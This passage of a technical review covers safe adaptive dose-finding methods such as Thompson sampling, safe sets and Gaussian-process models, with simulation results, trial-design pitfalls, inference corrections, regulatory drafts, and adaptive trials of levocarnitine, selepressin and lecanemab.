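l − L|d − d′| ≥ 70 and u + L|d − d′| ≤ 180

Suppose L is 50 and the confidence interval at 7 units runs from 120 to 150 mg/dl. The lower limit allows a change of up to 1 unit and the upper limit a change of up to 0.6, so the safe set becomes 6.4 to 7.6 units. If data from more meals narrow the interval to 130–140 mg/dl, the safe set grows to 6.2–7.8 units. A result at 7.8 units can then justify trying a slightly higher dose.

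The rule only adds doses, so an unsafe starting dose stays in the set. The sampler should soon stop choosing it because the measured glucose will be far from the target, but by then the patient will already have taken it.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022) describes a more cautious start, in which every simulated adult first takes 0.5 units of insulin with a meal containing 80 g of carbohydrate. This makes low glucose very unlikely but leaves nearly the whole meal uncovered, since at 10 g per unit the meal needs 8 units. The lowest dose isn't automatically safe, because glucose can also go too high.

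### Results in 30 simulated patients

Demirel and colleagues used a diabetes simulator accepted by the FDA to simulate ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. In the single-meal test, each patient had 30 different meals, and the algorithm chose 15 doses in a row for each meal without using results from the other meals. In the several-meal test, it alternated among the 30 meals and learned from all of them. The table gives the share of doses after which glucose fell below 70 or rose above 180 mg/dl.

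| Method | Too low, single meals | Too high, single meals | Too low, several meals | Too high, several meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 6.14% | 14.3% | – | – |
| Tuned calculator | 0.21% | 0% | – | – |
| Unrestricted Thompson sampling | 2.16% | 4.6% | 1.07% | 0.3% |
| Safe Thompson sampling | 0.29% | 3.1% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Safe Thompson sampling, tuned calculator | 0.04% | 0.2% | – | – |
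| ESCADA | 0.31% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| ESCADA, tuned calculator | 0.07% | 0.2% | – | – |

ESCADA and safe Thompson sampling use the same safe set, but ESCADA chooses the dose by a fixed rule. Both began with the untuned calculator unless otherwise noted in the table, so their starting doses were sometimes unsafe. Still, the safe set prevented seven in eight of the low-glucose events that unrestricted Thompson sampling caused with single meals.

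Tuning the calculator to each patient made a bigger difference than any of the algorithms. On its own, the tuned calculator caused 21 low readings per 10,000 doses and no high ones. Adding safe Thompson sampling reduced the low readings to about 4 but introduced about 20 high ones. This is probably an improvement, because low glucose is the more immediate danger and average glucose moved closer to the target, from 123.7 to 117.1 mg/dl. But someone had to tune the calculator by hand for every patient, which was possible only because the patients were simulated.

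Harm was also uneven across patients, which the averages don't show. With the untuned calculator, the rate of low glucose averaged 6% across patients, with a standard deviation of 19%. For 30 patients, those figures imply that at least one had low glucose after more than 60% of doses.

With several meals, safe Thompson sampling had higher regret than the unrestricted version, where regret is the total distance between glucose and its target. Average glucose was 116.5 mg/dl with the safe version and 112.4 mg/dl with the unrestricted one. Demirel and colleagues prove that for a single repeated meal, the safety rule adds at most a constant to their regret bound for ESCADA, provided every dose between a starting dose and the ideal one is safe. They give no regret bound for safe Thompson sampling.

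They also object to Thompson sampling because it can recommend different doses to the same patient for the same meal, even with no new data. If the posterior for the ideal dose has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, two recommendations will differ by 0.56 units on average. For a patient whose glucose drops by 37.5 mg/dl per unit, that amounts to a 21 mg/dl difference for no medical reason. Storing the random numbers would let a doctor reproduce a recommendation but not justify it. Since ESCADA did about as well without randomness, the objection seems sound for insulin.

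Later work on insulin has moved further away from random exploration. A November 2026 paper by Cai and colleagues also uses a Gaussian process, but constrains it to predict lower glucose after more insulin and higher glucose after more carbohydrate. Without this constraint, a model could learn the opposite from a patient's records, because people take their largest doses with their largest meals. The method also penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose and is designed to change the dose by at most 3 units at a time.

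In ten simulated adults who misjudged their carbohydrates by up to 30%, Thompson sampling raised the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl from 85.9% to 90.1%, compared with a calculator that used each patient's correct ratios. Cai and colleagues also applied it to records from 95 real patients, but only to check whether its advice looked reasonable, and nobody took the recommended doses.

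### Chemotherapy cycles and warfarin

An algorithm has much less time to learn in chemotherapy. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) simulates 12 cycles of 5-fluorouracil, a colorectal cancer drug that doctors usually dose by body surface area. Thompson sampling chooses among eight dose levels, and a cycle succeeds if the patient's total exposure to the drug falls within a therapeutic window.

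With no prior knowledge, the learner did about 3% worse than standard dosing, because 12 cycles are too few to compare eight doses. Shufaro and colleagues therefore measure the drug level in the patient's blood once, during a first cycle at the standard dose, and use a model of how the body clears the drug to form a prior. They calculate that such a model can at best reduce the uncertainty from eight equally likely doses to the equivalent of about four. In the simulation, this prior cut regret by 44% compared with standard dosing.

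A prior based on the population can also give high probability to the wrong dose for an individual. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability to one dose, but another dose would succeed 20 percentage points more often in this patient. Shufaro and colleagues calculate that it can then take at least about 15 cycles on a worse dose to become 90% sure of the right one, and at least about 30 to become 99% sure, which is far longer than the treatment would last. In their simulations, the model-based prior still beat standard dosing at every level of error they tried, but a published model of the drug generated the patients, so the clearance model was at least roughly the right kind.

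Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, also seems to suit Thompson sampling, since patients need very different doses and the wrong one can have severe consequences. Huang, Downs and Rahmani (2024), in *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit*, instead learned only from past records, partly out of concern for safety. Their dosing rules used no genetic data and did better than the baseline methods. Learning from records exposes nobody to an exploratory dose, but it provides little information about doses that doctors seldom prescribed to a given kind of patient.

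### Patients whom the average does not fit

Suppose women make up a fifth of a trial, and at a certain dose 45% of women and 20% of men have a toxicity. The average toxicity rate is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.25. If the target is 0.25, a method that ignores sex will rate this dose as exactly on target, even though the dose harms women at nearly twice the accepted rate. Enrolling more patients would only make the investigators more confident in this dose.

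*Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that women have a much higher risk of adverse drug effects than men across all classes of drug, and that race and ethnicity can also affect how people respond to a drug. Early trials tend to include too few women and members of ethnic minorities, so the dose they recommend is based mostly on other people's results.

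Giving each group its own sampler avoids a misleading average across groups, but it exposes patients in small groups to more exploration. Thompson sampling explores most where its estimates are least certain, which is in the groups with the fewest patients. Suppose a high dose has an expected score 0.5 below that of the standard dose in both of two groups. If the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 in the larger group, a patient there gets the high dose less than 0.1% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.7 in the smaller group, a patient there gets it 24% of the time. Patients in the smaller group would therefore be far more likely to get a risky dose, unless each group also had its own admissible set.

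Chien and colleagues avoid both problems with SAFE-T, which links the groups' toxicity curves in one Gaussian-process model. The stronger the link, the more one group's results affect the estimates for another. In a simple model like this, if the curves have a correlation of 0.9, even unlimited data from men would leave the standard deviation of the estimate for women at 44% of its original value. The initial estimates for women could then be better than those from a separate model, but their safe doses would be less certain than men's.

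SAFE-T chooses doses separately for each patient group, without Thompson sampling. In each group, it starts at the lowest dose, never skips a level, and permits a dose only if the upper confidence bound on the dose's toxicity in that group is within the limit. It first tests the highest permitted dose, then the permitted doses with the most uncertain estimates, and later looks for the most effective one. At the end, it recommends a dose for each group. Thompson sampling could replace its search for the most effective dose without changing the safety rule.

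SAFE-T gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best alternative, in 16 of 18 simulated scenarios with 51 participants split equally between two groups. Chien and colleagues then varied the groups' shares in trials of 201 participants, in a scenario where one group was more sensitive to the drug. The 3+3 rule and the continual reassessment method (CRM), which don't model the groups separately, gave the sensitive group many more unsafe doses than the other group. Another method that models them separately also gave the sensitive group noticeably more unsafe doses when that group was small, partly because the method starts by trying every dose. SAFE-T's rate of unsafe doses stayed low in both groups whatever their shares.

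It did less well when it could choose any dose on a continuous scale. In two of four such scenarios, more than a fifth of the doses given to at least one group were unsafe, despite a proof that all doses would be safe with high probability. The proof assumes that the true toxicity curves come from the model's prior, but the simulated curves did not.

Designers also have to define the groups before the trial. Sex and age are easy to record, but the difference that matters may be a gene, another illness or something nobody has thought to measure. In the trial of ABR-217620, for example, it may have been the type of cancer, which the model left out. Adding every plausible characteristic would again leave almost no patients of each kind.

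## Testing the design, running the trial and analysing it

Before the trial, designers can find out what the algorithm would do if the drug or its patients departed from their model in the most likely ways. They can't foresee every departure, so they should also decide beforehand how to detect problems during the trial. They also need a way to analyse data in which each patient's dose depended on earlier patients' results.

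### Simulating drugs that don't fit the model

To test a design, statisticians invent a drug by choosing its toxicity and efficacy rates at every dose, then simulate the trial thousands of times. The algorithm receives the simulated patients' outcomes but not those rates. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards. The draft recommends simulating the full plausible range of assumptions, including dropout and enrolment rates, and comparing the design with one whose behaviour statisticians already understand. For a dose-finding trial that uses Thompson sampling, that could be the continual reassessment method (CRM) or BOIN.

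The invented drugs shouldn't all come from the algorithm's own prior. If they do, the prior is right on average by construction, and the simulation can't show how badly the trial would perform with a wrong one. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, therefore distinguishes the analysis prior, which the trial will use, from design priors, which generate the invented drugs. It advises sponsors to include pessimistic design priors.

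The table lists some simulations that a dose-finding sampler should go through, with a reason to reject the design in each case.

| Simulated problem | Figure to watch | Reason to reject the design |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity stays near 0.05 for four doses, then jumps to 0.60 | Patients given the fifth dose or higher | Several cohorts get these doses before the trial retreats |
| Every dose is too toxic | Patients treated before the trial stops | Many trials run to the end |
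| The highest dose is the right one | Correct recommendations and underdosed patients | Trials seldom reach the highest dose |
| Half the toxicities appear after the next cohort has started | Overdosed patients, with and without the delay | The delay causes many more overdoses |
| Patients with toxicities often drop out unrecorded | Recommendations above the target toxicity | The final dose is often too high |
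| The prior favours a dose two levels too high | Overdosed patients in the first few cohorts | The data correct the prior only after many overdoses |

An average can hide disastrous simulation runs. Suppose one design overdoses three patients in every trial, while another overdoses nobody in nine trials out of ten and 30 patients in the tenth. Both average three. Designers should therefore report the number of overdosed patients in the worst 5% of runs, and in the single worst run, alongside the average. Rare disasters take many runs to find. If none occurs in 1,000 runs, the true frequency could still be about 0.3%. FDA's E20 draft suggests that estimating the chance of wrongly declaring a drug effective may require 100,000 runs or more.

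The investigators should agree on their limits before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to excuse a bad scenario as unrealistic. For example, they might reject any design that, in more than 5% of runs, gives more than six patients a dose with a toxicity probability above 0.50. They should also reject a sampler that overdoses more patients than the CRM without recommending the right dose more often.

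### Cohorts and the first patients

Treating patients in cohorts saves time, but everyone in a cohort takes the same risk before anyone knows the result. If three people start a new dose together and it harms half of those who take it, 1.5 of them will have a toxicity on average. If they start one at a time and dosing halts after the first toxicity, the average falls to 0.88. Treating patients one at a time makes the trial longer, particularly if doctors have to watch each patient for 28 days. Larger cohorts also leave fewer chances to adapt, since 36 patients make twelve cohorts of three but only six cohorts of six.

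Two toxicities in a new cohort of three are a warning but not proof that the dose is too toxic, because they can occur by chance even at a dose that is exactly on target. If this keeps happening as the trial opens new doses, the drug is probably more toxic than the model predicts.

Many designs fix the first assignments in advance so that a few chance results don't dominate later ones. Suppose two doses each work half the time. With only three patients on each, there is a 3% chance that one dose works for all three and the other for none. With uniform priors, Thompson sampling would then give the next patient the dose that worked with a probability of 0.986. If the assignment probability jumps this far at the first update, the fixed stage was probably too short.

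In phase II, the fixed stage can use equal randomisation, as in the trials that Kanrar and colleagues simulated. Equal randomisation would be dangerous in phase I, where the first patients should start at the lowest dose. Even in phase II, randomising 24 people equally to a placebo and three doses puts six on the highest dose before the algorithm has adapted. The safety rules must therefore apply from the first patient.

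### Toxicities that arrive late

Suppose doctors watch for toxicities over 28 days. Of six patients given the same dose, one has had a toxicity, two have finished the 28 days safely, and three have been well for seven days so far. Counting all six gives a toxicity rate of 1/6, or 17%, but this treats the three recent patients as safe too early. Leaving those three out gives 1/3, or 33%. Estimates made this way are usually too high, because a toxicity is recorded on the day it appears, but a safe result only after the full 28 days.

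A common compromise is to count each patient still in follow-up as a fraction of a safe patient, equal to the share of the follow-up period completed. The three patients then count as a quarter each, and the estimate is 1/3.75, or 27%. This works if toxicities are about equally likely on any day. If they mostly appear in the fourth week, seven days without one are almost no evidence of safety, and the estimate is again too low.

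Investigators can detect the problem by plotting when toxicities begin and by checking whether the rate at each dose climbs as patients complete their follow-up. If many toxicities begin near day 28, others are probably appearing after doctors have stopped checking for them. Limiting how many patients on the highest dose are still in follow-up at one time reduces the possible harm but slows enrolment. FDA's E20 draft warns that an adaptive design may not be worth using when patients enrol much faster than their results arrive.

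### Outcomes that never arrive

In *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated two-treatment trials in which some outcomes were missing and the algorithm used only the recorded ones. Algorithms that explore a lot kept assigning patients to the treatment with more missing outcomes, because the missing data made it seem less well tested.

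For example, suppose treatment A has worked for 12 of 20 patients and treatment B for 8 of 20. With uniform priors, Thompson sampling gives the next patient B about 10% of the time. If half of B's outcomes are missing, so that the record has 4 successes in 10, it gives the next patient B about 15% of the time. More patients then get the treatment that looks worse, and their outcomes may go missing too.

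Chen and colleagues found that it helped to fill in each missing outcome with the treatment's average so far. In the example, this restores B's record to 8 in 20 and its chance to 10%. But they assumed that, within each treatment, bad outcomes were no more likely to be missing than good ones. That assumption may fail in a dose-finding trial, where people can drop out because the drug has made them ill.

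Suppose ten patients take a dose and four have a toxicity, but two of those four leave before doctors record theirs. The data then contain 2 toxicities in 8 patients, or 25%. Filling in the two missing outcomes with the average keeps the estimate at 25% but makes it look more certain. Counting both dropouts as toxicities gives the true 40%. That rule is safer during the trial, though it makes a dose look too toxic if people leave for other reasons. A dropout rate that rises with the dose is a strong sign that the missing outcomes include toxicities.

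### When the patients change

Suppose two doses, A and B, work equally well. The first 50 patients are very ill, and either dose helps 40% of them. The trial gives each dose to 25 of them, and chance results then lead the sampler to assign B more often. The next 50 patients are healthier, with a success rate of 60% on either dose, and 40 of them get B. Overall, A has worked for 16 of 35 patients (46%) and B for 34 of 65 (52%), although there is no difference between the doses.

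Investigators often enrol the sickest patients first and reach the higher doses later. The higher doses then go to people who tolerate them better, which can make a dangerous dose look safe. To notice this, investigators need to compare early and late patients on the same dose, which is possible only if the trial keeps using that dose. Thompson sampling helps because its random draws sometimes assign patients to doses used earlier.

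FDA's E20 draft describes time trends as perhaps the most worrying weakness of response-adaptive randomisation. One remedy is to change the assignment probabilities only once or a few times, analyse each stage separately and combine the results with weights fixed in advance. This removes much of the confusion between time trends and dose effects, but it also slows the trial's response to bad results.

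### Stopping the trial and overruling the algorithm

A trial needs a rule for stopping when even the lowest dose is too toxic, and another for when no tolerable dose works. Designers can use simulations to set the thresholds for both. During the trial, it is a warning sign if the lowest dose's probability of being too toxic stays just under the stopping threshold for several cohorts, because patients are then still taking a dose that is probably harmful.

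Statistical thresholds are not enough, because the algorithm counts a death as one toxicity. Under the exclusion rule described earlier, with a target of 0.30, a dose would remain available even if it killed the first patient who received it. The protocol should therefore pause dosing for everyone after any death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. In the Rennes trial, such a pause would have prevented five volunteers from receiving their sixth dose.

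FDA's E20 draft, which is mainly about large confirmatory trials, gives this oversight to an independent data monitoring committee. The committee sees the results for each treatment and advises the company, whose staff generally do not see those results. The committee should include a statistician who understands the adaptive method and should agree to the rules before the trial begins. The draft also favours analysis methods that remain valid when the committee departs from the planned rule, for instance because the more effective dose has an unexpected side effect.

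Doctors may also refuse a dose the sampler draws, and this can distort the data. Suppose a dose harms 20% of robust patients and 50% of frail ones, and half the patients are frail. If doctors quietly give frail patients something milder, the recorded toxicity rate for the dose will be 20% instead of 35%. Investigators should record the drawn dose, the dose actually given, the assignment probabilities and the reason for any change. If most overrides go in the same direction, doctors probably know something the model leaves out, and the designers should add it to the rules.

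### Why simple averages mislead

Even with complete data and a patient population that does not change, the average observed outcome at each dose is biased. Suppose three patients take a dose with a true toxicity probability of 0.30. The trial drops the dose if two or three of them have a toxicity, and otherwise gives it to three more patients. Over many such trials, the observed toxicity rate averages 0.34, because high early rates end testing of the dose, while low early rates are averaged with three more results. But in the trials that keep the dose, the observed rate averages only 0.24, because a dose is kept partly by luck. Investigators who look only at the doses that were kept will therefore underestimate their toxicity.

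Inverse-probability weighting corrects for uneven assignment by dividing each result by the probability that the patient would get that dose. In the example with changing patients, the probability of getting A was 0.5 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. A's 10 early successes therefore count twice and its 6 late successes five times, which makes 50 successes for 100 patients. B's 10 early successes also count twice and its 24 late ones count 1.25 times, so B also has 50 and the false difference between the doses disappears.

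Large weights make the estimate noisy, since one unusual patient may count as five or twenty. Kanrar and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a prediction from a model. For patient i and dose a, they calculate

μ̂ₐ(xᵢ) + [1(Aᵢ = a) / qᵢ(a)] × (Rᵢ − μ̂ₐ(xᵢ))

Here μ̂ₐ(xᵢ) is the predicted outcome for someone with characteristics xᵢ, Rᵢ is the actual outcome, and qᵢ(a) is the probability that the patient would get dose a. The term 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if the patient got that dose and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient had a 0.2 probability of getting dose a and got it, and the model predicted a benefit of 10 but the actual benefit was 12. This patient contributes 10 + 2/0.2, or 20, and a similar patient who got another dose contributes 10. With plain weighting, the two would contribute 60 and 0.

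The average of these values estimates the dose's mean effect. The researchers fit the model to the odd-numbered patients and apply it to the even-numbered ones, then do the reverse, so that a patient's own result doesn't influence the prediction for that patient. The estimate stays valid in large trials even if the model is wrong, because the researchers know the exact assignment probabilities, which the trial's computer set.

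Repeated checking creates a separate problem. If statisticians calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval at ten evenly spaced points in a trial, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them misses the truth. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals which, with 95% probability, all contain the truth, so investigators can look whenever they like and stop for any reason. After n patients, the version that Kanrar and colleagues use is

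estimate ± √[2(nρ²σ̂² + 1) × log(√(nρ²σ̂² + 1)/α) / (n²ρ²)]

where σ̂² is the variance of the values being averaged, α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and ρ determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest. If σ̂ is 1 and ρ follows their recipe for a first look after 60 patients, the margin after 200 patients is 0.21, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary interval. Reaching 0.14 would take about 490 patients. The 95% guarantee is also approximate and holds only once enough patients have enrolled, so a phase I trial of 36 people shouldn't rely on it.

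### Dangerous doses and the minimum probability

Inverse-probability weighting can't repair the estimate for a dose that the trial has dropped, because the probability of getting that dose is then zero and weighting can't replace the missing data from patients who never took it. Kanrar and colleagues call the requirement "positivity", meaning that every patient must have some chance of getting every dose. Safety rules deliberately violate this requirement when they drop a dose.

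Positivity can also fail by accident. Their algorithm estimates each dose's probability of being best from a limited number of random draws. If the true probability is 0.001 and the computer makes 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that the dose is not the best in any of them, and its assignment probability becomes zero. Setting a minimum assignment probability, or "clipping", prevents this.

The table shows the harm a minimum allocation would cause in a trial of 200 people if one dose harmed 60% of those who took it and stayed at the minimum throughout. The standard error is in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

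| Minimum probability | Patients on the dose | Expected toxicities | Weight of each result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.2 | 100 | 0.71 |

A minimum of 0.01 harms few patients but makes the estimate nearly useless. Raising it to 0.10 gives a decent estimate but makes about twelve people ill.

The simplest solution is to apply the minimum only to admissible doses and give up on unbiased estimates for the rest. This loses little, because nobody needs a precise toxicity rate for a dose that no one should take. The main drawback is that the trial sometimes drops a good dose by chance, leaving no data with which to discover the mistake.

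Statisticians can also analyse each dose using only the patients who enrolled while it was permitted. A confidence sequence suits this because it remains valid no matter when the trial drops the dose. But this approach assumes that later patients would have responded in the same way. Trials also often drop toxic doses after three to six patients, long before the approximation is reliable.

Another option is to estimate the response at the dropped doses from a fitted dose–response curve. This uses all the data, but the estimates depend on the shape assumed for the curve, and the main reason for weighting was to avoid that dependence.

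If a safety rule excludes some kinds of patient from a dose, such as people with poor kidney function, the trial can still produce a sound estimate of the dose's effect in everyone else, but it provides no evidence about the effect in the people excluded. For most dose-finding trials, the best compromise seems to be a strict set of admissible doses, each with a minimum probability of being assigned, because the information this gives up is about doses that the evidence already counts against.

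### Separate rules for treatment and the final choice

The best rule for assigning doses during a trial may not be the best rule for choosing one at the end. *Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents* (Wang and Love, October 2026) proposes separate rules for these two decisions in trials that combine two drugs. The final rule picks the combination with the highest estimated efficacy among those whose mean toxicity has a probability greater than τ of being below a limit. If no combination meets this condition, the rule picks the one that comes closest.

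During the trial, they assign participants by looking one cohort ahead. For each permitted combination, they consider the results the next cohort might have, update the estimates for each possible result, and calculate how much the efficacy of the final choice would change on average. The next cohort gets the combination with the largest expected improvement. This method doesn't use Thompson sampling, although Thompson sampling could assign the participants with the same rule for the final choice.

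Wang and Love compared their lookahead rule with three others on an invented response surface for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Each simulated trial had 25 possible combinations and 40 participants. Efficacy is the reduction in breathing events per hour. The results are averages over five values of τ from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Rule for assigning participants | Efficacy of the final choice | Final choice above the toxicity limit | Participants above the limit |
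|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 7.46 | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| Expected improvement in efficacy, weighted by safety | 6.72 | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Test where toxicity is uncertain and near the limit | 7.36 | 11.9% | 27.1% |
| Reduce uncertainty about which combinations are safe | 8.02 | 18.7% | 22.4% |

The lookahead rule exposed about three fewer participants per trial to an excessive combination than testing near the limit did, but it recommended an excessive combination in seven more trials out of every 100. Testing near the toxicity limit puts participants at risk but makes the final choice safer, so reporting only one of these figures can make a design look much better than it is. Wang and Love recommend reporting both, along with efficacy, early stopping and use of the fallback.

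In trials that opened the combinations gradually, making the final rule stricter by raising τ from 0.7 to 0.9 cut the lookahead rule's excessive recommendations from 18.5% to 4.5% of trials. It also raised the share of trials that stopped without a recommendation from 3% to 17%, and efficacy in the remaining trials dropped from 7.3 to 5.4.

The comparison also depended on how well the model described the data. When the analysis assumed half the true variability in toxicity, the lookahead rule recommended excessive doses more often than the rule that reduces uncertainty about safety, at least in trials of 40 or 80 participants. When the analysis assumed twice the true variability, the lookahead rule recommended them less often.

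The overdose figures in the table exclude each trial's first four participants, whose doses were spread across the range before the safety rule took effect. The simulations also had no late toxicities, dropouts or safety committee, and every scenario contained an acceptable combination. The combination chosen at the end could be one that no participant had taken. There are strong reasons to judge the two decisions separately, but the lookahead rule isn't ready for patients.

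### What regulators ask for

Most of the relevant documents were still drafts in early December 2026. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, except where it cites a law or regulation. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because the FDA reviews their trials.

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian methods on 12 January 2026. The draft mainly concerns trials intended to prove that a drug works. Its short passage on cancer dose-finding describes the CRM, BOIN and similar designs without prescribing one. For modern targeted drugs, it refers to the alternatives to the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) in the agency's final guidance on cancer drug dosages, dated August 2024.

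For a Bayesian design, FDA asks companies to justify the prior, test what happens when the data contradict it, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. If they rely on simulations, they should submit a full report with the code. A complex design also needs a comparison with simpler ones. Ji (2026) argues in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the central message for companies is that the agency allows Bayesian methods but they must justify their choices in advance.

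ICH endorsed its draft guideline on adaptive designs for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published it that September. ICH does not seem to have finalised it since. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a report on the June 2026 assembly, names an annex on good clinical practice as the guideline adopted there, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports the adoption of a different guideline in November. Existing regional guidance applies until the adaptive-design guideline is final.

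The draft covers confirmatory trials, although FDA's version adds that its principles are relevant to every phase. It permits response-adaptive randomisation if the company specifies the procedure in advance, deals with time trends and uses analysis methods that control false positives. It warns that an algorithm driven by efficacy may assign too few patients to a slightly less effective treatment with a better balance of benefit and risk. It also says that an adaptive confirmatory trial should generally not replace a proper comparison of doses beforehand.

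The European Medicines Agency (EMA) consulted on the same text. In *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, it asks for further examples of where Bayesian methods could be useful, and in *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline*, it says that the responses will go to the ICH working group. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies like much of the draft but object to having to justify an adaptive design, arguing that a conventional design needs less justification. Their complaint is fair for a design with one planned interim check, but less fair for an algorithm that can change every patient's dose.

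Two newer FDA draft guidances deal with the start of human testing. One, from June 2026, concerns using models of the body's biology to choose a first dose near the lowest expected to have any effect. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the agency considers this approach especially useful for drugs that strongly activate the immune system. The other is meant to help companies develop first-in-human studies of drugs for solid tumours, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on early-phase IND studies for solid tumors*.

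## Trials that assigned doses adaptively, and whether exploration was fair to their patients

At least two trials have used Thompson sampling to choose patients' drug doses, both in septic shock, a complication of infection in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Both limited the method by starting with fixed assignment probabilities, keeping about a third of patients on placebo, and applying it only to those who got the drug. A third trial, of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, used a closely related method. None of the three was a phase I trial, so investigators already had some idea of which doses people could tolerate.

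### Levocarnitine in septic shock

Levocarnitine helps cells use fat for energy. In *Effect of Levocarnitine vs Placebo as an Adjunctive Treatment for Septic Shock*, Jones, Puskarich and colleagues (2018) assigned 250 patients at 16 US medical centres to a placebo or to 6, 12 or 18 g of the drug over 12 hours.

The first 40 patients had equal chances of each option. After that, a computer updated the chances every 12 patients, making each dose's chance proportional to the probability that it reduced organ failure the most. After the first 40 patients, 145 were assigned to levocarnitine, 96 of them to the 18 g dose. In the table, a higher illness score means a sicker patient on arrival, and a more negative change means a better recovery.

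| Group | Patients | Mean age | Median illness score (APACHE II) | Change in organ-failure score after 48 hours | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 75 | 60 | 23 | −1.80 | 34 of 74 |
| 6 g | 35 | 68 | 25 | −0.34 | 20 of 34 |
| 12 g | 34 | 65 | 24 | −1.68 | 16 of 32 |
| 18 g | 106 | 60 | 19 | −2.15 | 45 of 104 |

The 18 g dose had a 78% probability of reducing organ failure more than placebo did. Jones and colleagues had required 90%, so the trial was negative.

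The adaptation made the most important comparison, 18 g against placebo, more precise. With 106 patients on 18 g and 75 on placebo, the trial measured the difference about as precisely as a trial that randomised 350 people equally among four groups would have. The adaptation made the estimate for 6 g less precise, to a level that an equally randomised trial of about 190 people could have matched.

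It is harder to tell whether the patients benefited. The death rate was 59% on 6 g and 43% on 18 g. If the doses alone caused that gap, favouring 18 g prevented about five deaths compared with an equal split. But the 6 g patients were eight years older on average and sicker on arrival, and a gap this size between such small groups could be chance. The mix of patients may also have changed during the five-year trial, in which case healthier late arrivals would have gone mostly to 18 g. The 6 g group even did worse than the placebo group, which is odd for the lowest of three doses.

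The assignment rule was based only on organ failure, so patients relied on an independent board for protection against side effects. The board reviewed safety after the first 40 patients, then after a third and two thirds of enrolment, and could stop the trial.

### Selepressin in septic shock

Selepressin raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Laterre, Berry and colleagues tested it in 868 patients at 63 hospitals in Europe and the United States (*Effect of Selepressin vs Placebo on Ventilator- and Vasopressor-Free Days*, 2019). The infusion started at 1.7, 2.5 or 3.5 ng per kilogram of body weight per minute. A third of the first 200 patients got placebo, and the rest were split evenly among the three rates. After that, the placebo share stayed the same, and each month a computer reset the odds of being assigned each rate in proportion to the probability that it was the most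 beneficial.

The protocol also allowed a fourth starting rate, 5 ng, if there were no safety concerns and the data gave at least a 50% probability that 3.5 ng was better than 2.5 ng. The second condition is weak because, even if the two rates worked equally well, investigators checking from the 200th patient to the 800th would find it met at some point in roughly four out of five trials. However, 17 monthly updates passed without anyone starting at 5 ng.

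However, doctors could raise any patient's infusion by up to half to maintain blood pressure. Someone who started at 3.5 ng could therefore reach 5.25 ng, more than the starting rate that the protocol was withholding. This also made the doses harder to compare, because a patient in the 1.7 ng group could end up on more than the starting rate of the 2.5 ng group.

The trial stopped for futility at the end of its first part, after enrolling fewer than half of its maximum of 1,800 patients. In the first month, patients on selepressin averaged 15.0 days alive and free of ventilators and blood-pressure drugs, compared with 14.5 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. By day 90, 40.6% of the selepressin patients and 39.4% of the placebo patients had died.

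The early stop can't be credited to adaptive assignment, because a trial with equal randomisation could have used the same futility rule. Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that testing a drug with no visible effect reveals little about how well the design works. They did show that a large trial can run this way, since the monthly updates never interrupted enrolment and neither hospitals nor patients raised concerns about the design.

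### Lecanemab and the barred gene carriers

Lecanemab is an antibody against amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. *A randomized, double-blind, phase 2b proof-of-concept clinical trial* (Swanson, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared five lecanemab regimens with placebo in 856 people. The trial was designed to find the simplest regimen that achieved at least 90% of the greatest possible effect.

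The first 196 participants were assigned at fixed odds, with 56 on placebo and 28 on each regimen. A computer then updated the odds at 250 participants and after every 50 more, favouring the regimens most likely to be the target. The main outcome was not known for a year, so a model predicted it from tests done every three months.

Shortly before the 350th participant, data from the trial showed that people with two copies of the gene variant ApoE4 had the highest risk of symptomatic brain swelling on the top regimen, 10 mg/kg every two weeks. One regulator asked the investigators to stop giving that regimen to anyone with even one copy, which made about 70% of participants ineligible for it. Twenty-five carriers who had been on it for less than six months had to stop treatment. The computer then assigned carriers and non-carriers separately, while keeping each regimen's overall share the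 same.

| Regimen | People assigned | ApoE4 carriers | Brain swelling or fluid on scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 247 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 mg/kg every two weeks | 52 | 73% | 1.9% |
| 5 mg/kg monthly | 51 | 77% | 2.0% |
| 5 mg/kg every two weeks | 92 | 91% | 3.3% |
| 10 mg/kg monthly | 253 | 89% | 9.9% |
| 10 mg/kg every two weeks | 161 | 30% | 9.9% |

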